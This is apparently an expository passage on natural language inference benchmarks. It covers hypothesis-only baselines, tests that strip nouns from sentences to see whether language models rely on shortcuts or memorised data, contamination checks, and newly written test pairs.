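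A RoBERTa model trained on only the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI scored 71.8% on SNLI, 62.0% on MultiNLI and 29 to 33% on the three rounds of ANLI, so the usual cues didn't help on ANLI. Adding ANLI's hypotheses to the training data raised its scores on the three rounds to 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%, so ANLI has some cues of its own. When RoBERTa was also given the passages, it scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%, so the passages hardly helped in the last two rounds. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the pairs.

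Training on ANLI also helped with some of the older template tests. RoBERTa's accuracy on the numerical stress test rose from 62.1% to 80.6%, but its accuracy with idle negation stayed at about 62%.

### Removing the nouns

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, by Aarne Talman and Stergios Chatzikyriakidis, tests recent language models on sentence pairs after removing whole classes of words, such as nouns, from both sentences. Without nouns, "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes "Two are running through a", and "The pets are sitting on a couch" becomes "The are sitting on a". In earlier experiments of this kind, people found many of the pairs difficult or impossible to label.

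To compare systems that start from different scores, the researchers calculate the share of above-chance performance that each one keeps:

*R* = 100 × (*s*_pert − *c*) / (*s*_clean − *c*),

where *s*_clean is the accuracy on the original pairs, *s*_pert is the accuracy after the change, and *c* is the accuracy of guessing. Fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MultiNLI and 72.8% without nouns. With three labels, *c* is 33.3%, so *R* = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72%.

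Language models need a correction first, because damaged sentences push them towards one answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI pairs, up from 52%. Some of its wrong answers came from this general preference and not from a failure to tell the pairs apart. Centred accuracy removes the preference by subtracting each label's average score before choosing the highest. The scores in this example are invented:

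| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over all pairs | −2.0 | −0.3 | −3.0 |
| Score for one pair | −1.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 |
| Difference | +1.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The uncorrected answer for this pair is "neutral", which has the highest score. But the model favours "neutral" everywhere, and less than usual here, so the centred answer is "entailment". The correction raises DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share from 22% to 49%.

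The table shows the percentage of above-chance performance that remained. ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds. In the columns for inputs without nouns, the figures for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 have no correction for answer bias, because these models return no label scores.

| System | MultiNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MultiNLI, no premise | ANLI, no premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
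| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 | | |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 39 | 30 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 32 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 27 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 26 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 29 | 33 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 17 | 32 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | | |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43 | 38 | | |

Every system that answers directly kept more on MultiNLI (36 to 72%) than on ANLI (14 to 29%). Size made little difference. The two OLMo models, which differ in size but had the same training data, kept nearly the same share on MultiNLI. The contrast between datasets holds even for RoBERTa, although its ANLI score comes from a larger version trained on ANLI.

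The six models with results for both tests kept 17 to 39% on MultiNLI without the premise, but 47 to 70% without the nouns, so they must have used something from the premise as well as cues in the hypothesis. They could have relied on word overlap or made a legitimate inference from the remaining words. For example, a reader who sees "opened in" and "did not open in" can reasonably guess "contradiction" without knowing what opened.

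On ANLI, five of the six did better with no premise than with the nouns removed from both sentences. A model may be able to recall a fact about a person or place in Wikipedia from the intact hypothesis alone. So ANLI may be hard without nouns partly because its hypotheses contain many names and facts, and not only because it lacks MultiNLI's cues.

Grok 4.7, the only system that reasons before answering, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI. This gap is much smaller than for most of the other systems, but it is based on 400 pairs from MultiNLI and 400 from each round of ANLI. Chance could move the MultiNLI figure by about 13 points in either direction. With only one reasoning model, we also can't tell whether reasoning caused the smaller gap.

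### Cues or memorised test pairs?

A model might also recognise a damaged MultiNLI pair because the original was in its pre-training data. Elazar and colleagues raised this possibility for GPT-3. After a premise swap, GPT-3 changed its answer in 92.9% of MultiNLI cases with no examples in the prompt, but in only 62.0% with nine. Memorisation doesn't easily explain that drop, though, since a model that had memorised the pairs should also recognise them without examples.

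Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for memorisation in three ways:

- They hid one word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill it in. When the word didn't occur elsewhere in the item, it succeeded 29% of the time on MultiNLI and 27 to 34% on ANLI, so MultiNLI was no more familiar.
- They measured how probable two models found the rarest words in each item, since unusually high values can indicate text seen in training. For OLMo 3 32B, the highest values were on ANLI's first two rounds, not on MultiNLI.
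- They searched OLMo's public training data for runs of 13 words from the test items. They found 21% of MultiNLI's premises, but more than 70% of the premises in ANLI's first two rounds, which come from Wikipedia. Long hypotheses turned up only 1 to 4% of the time in both datasets.

The models therefore kept less of their performance on ANLI, whose source texts were more common in OLMo's training data. Within a dataset, they also didn't keep more of it on pairs whose premise was found in that data. In 80 comparisons between pairs with found and unfound premises, seven differences were statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with about four expected by chance, and they went in both directions.

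This evidence is incomplete because half of the 80 comparisons involve Qwen and Muse Glimmer, whose training data may differ from OLMo's. The search also used the data for OLMo 2, an earlier version, and couldn't detect paraphrased copies. The hosted models, such as GPT-4o, may still have memorised MultiNLI.

Cues predicted the losses better, at least in some models. As in Gururangan and colleagues' study, a hypothesis-only classifier split MultiNLI into easy and hard pairs. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy pairs than on the hard ones when the nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller OLMo model showed the same pattern, but GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy pairs when the nouns were removed.

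### New sentences with and without cues

The best test of memorisation uses sentences that no model has been trained on. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 write hypotheses in two styles, one following MultiNLI's instructions and examples and the other avoiding the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those where every label matched the intended one and nobody had reported a problem.

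This left 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style, 148 meant to avoid its cues and 52 made from successive versions of Wikipedia articles. A classifier trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses alone labelled 65.5% of the MultiNLI-style pairs correctly, compared with 54.3% on MultiNLI. As in Proebsting and Poliak's study, the language models had exaggerated the cues. The classifier still scored 41.9% on the pairs meant to avoid cues, so some cues probably remained.

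The table shows the percentage of above-chance performance that the models kept on the new pairs.

| Model | No nouns: MultiNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
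| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | | |

When nouns were removed, the models kept about as much of their accuracy on the new MultiNLI-style pairs as on MultiNLI, or somewhat more. They can't have memorised the new pairs, so memorisation isn't needed to explain the MultiNLI results. All eight models also kept more accuracy on the new MultiNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs. Some of these gaps are small for so few pairs, such as 4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a quirk in the sentences would affect every model. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, and most pairs had only one human label.

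The order reverses when only nouns and verbs remain, which removes "not", "no" and "never". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take this as a sign that the models used these words as cues. But removing "not" also changes the meaning. "The festival did not open" becomes "festival did open", which a careful reader would now call an entailment. Negation words occur in 39% of the MultiNLI-style contradictions, or about 13% of all pairs in that style if the labels are evenly split. Getting all of those wrong would lower the share by about 20 points, and the actual gaps are 12 to 26 points. The reversal could therefore occur even in a model that handles negation correctly.

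Grok 4.7 also seems to benefit from cues on the new pairs. When nouns were removed, its score fell 22.7 points less on the MultiNLI-style pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the rest. With the sentences intact, all eight models labelled at least 93% of the cue-free pairs correctly, so they can evidently make these inferences without cues, even if they use cues when other information is missing.

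### Answering from knowledge

A model can also answer correctly without the evidence if it has already learned the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this on 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset in which the wording of the question gives almost no clue to the answer. With the evidence removed, five models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance, compared with 26 to 51% on MultiNLI. These figures use a measure that ignores any general tendency to answer "yes". Keeping only the nouns and verbs in the evidence barely lowered performance, because the models needed so little of it.

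The same can happen in fact verification whenever a claim concerns something well known. A model that has learned where Aristotle studied can label the true and false versions of the claim correctly without using the evidence. Schuster and colleagues' false evidence prevents this, because the correct label depends on the evidence even where it contradicts what the model has learned.
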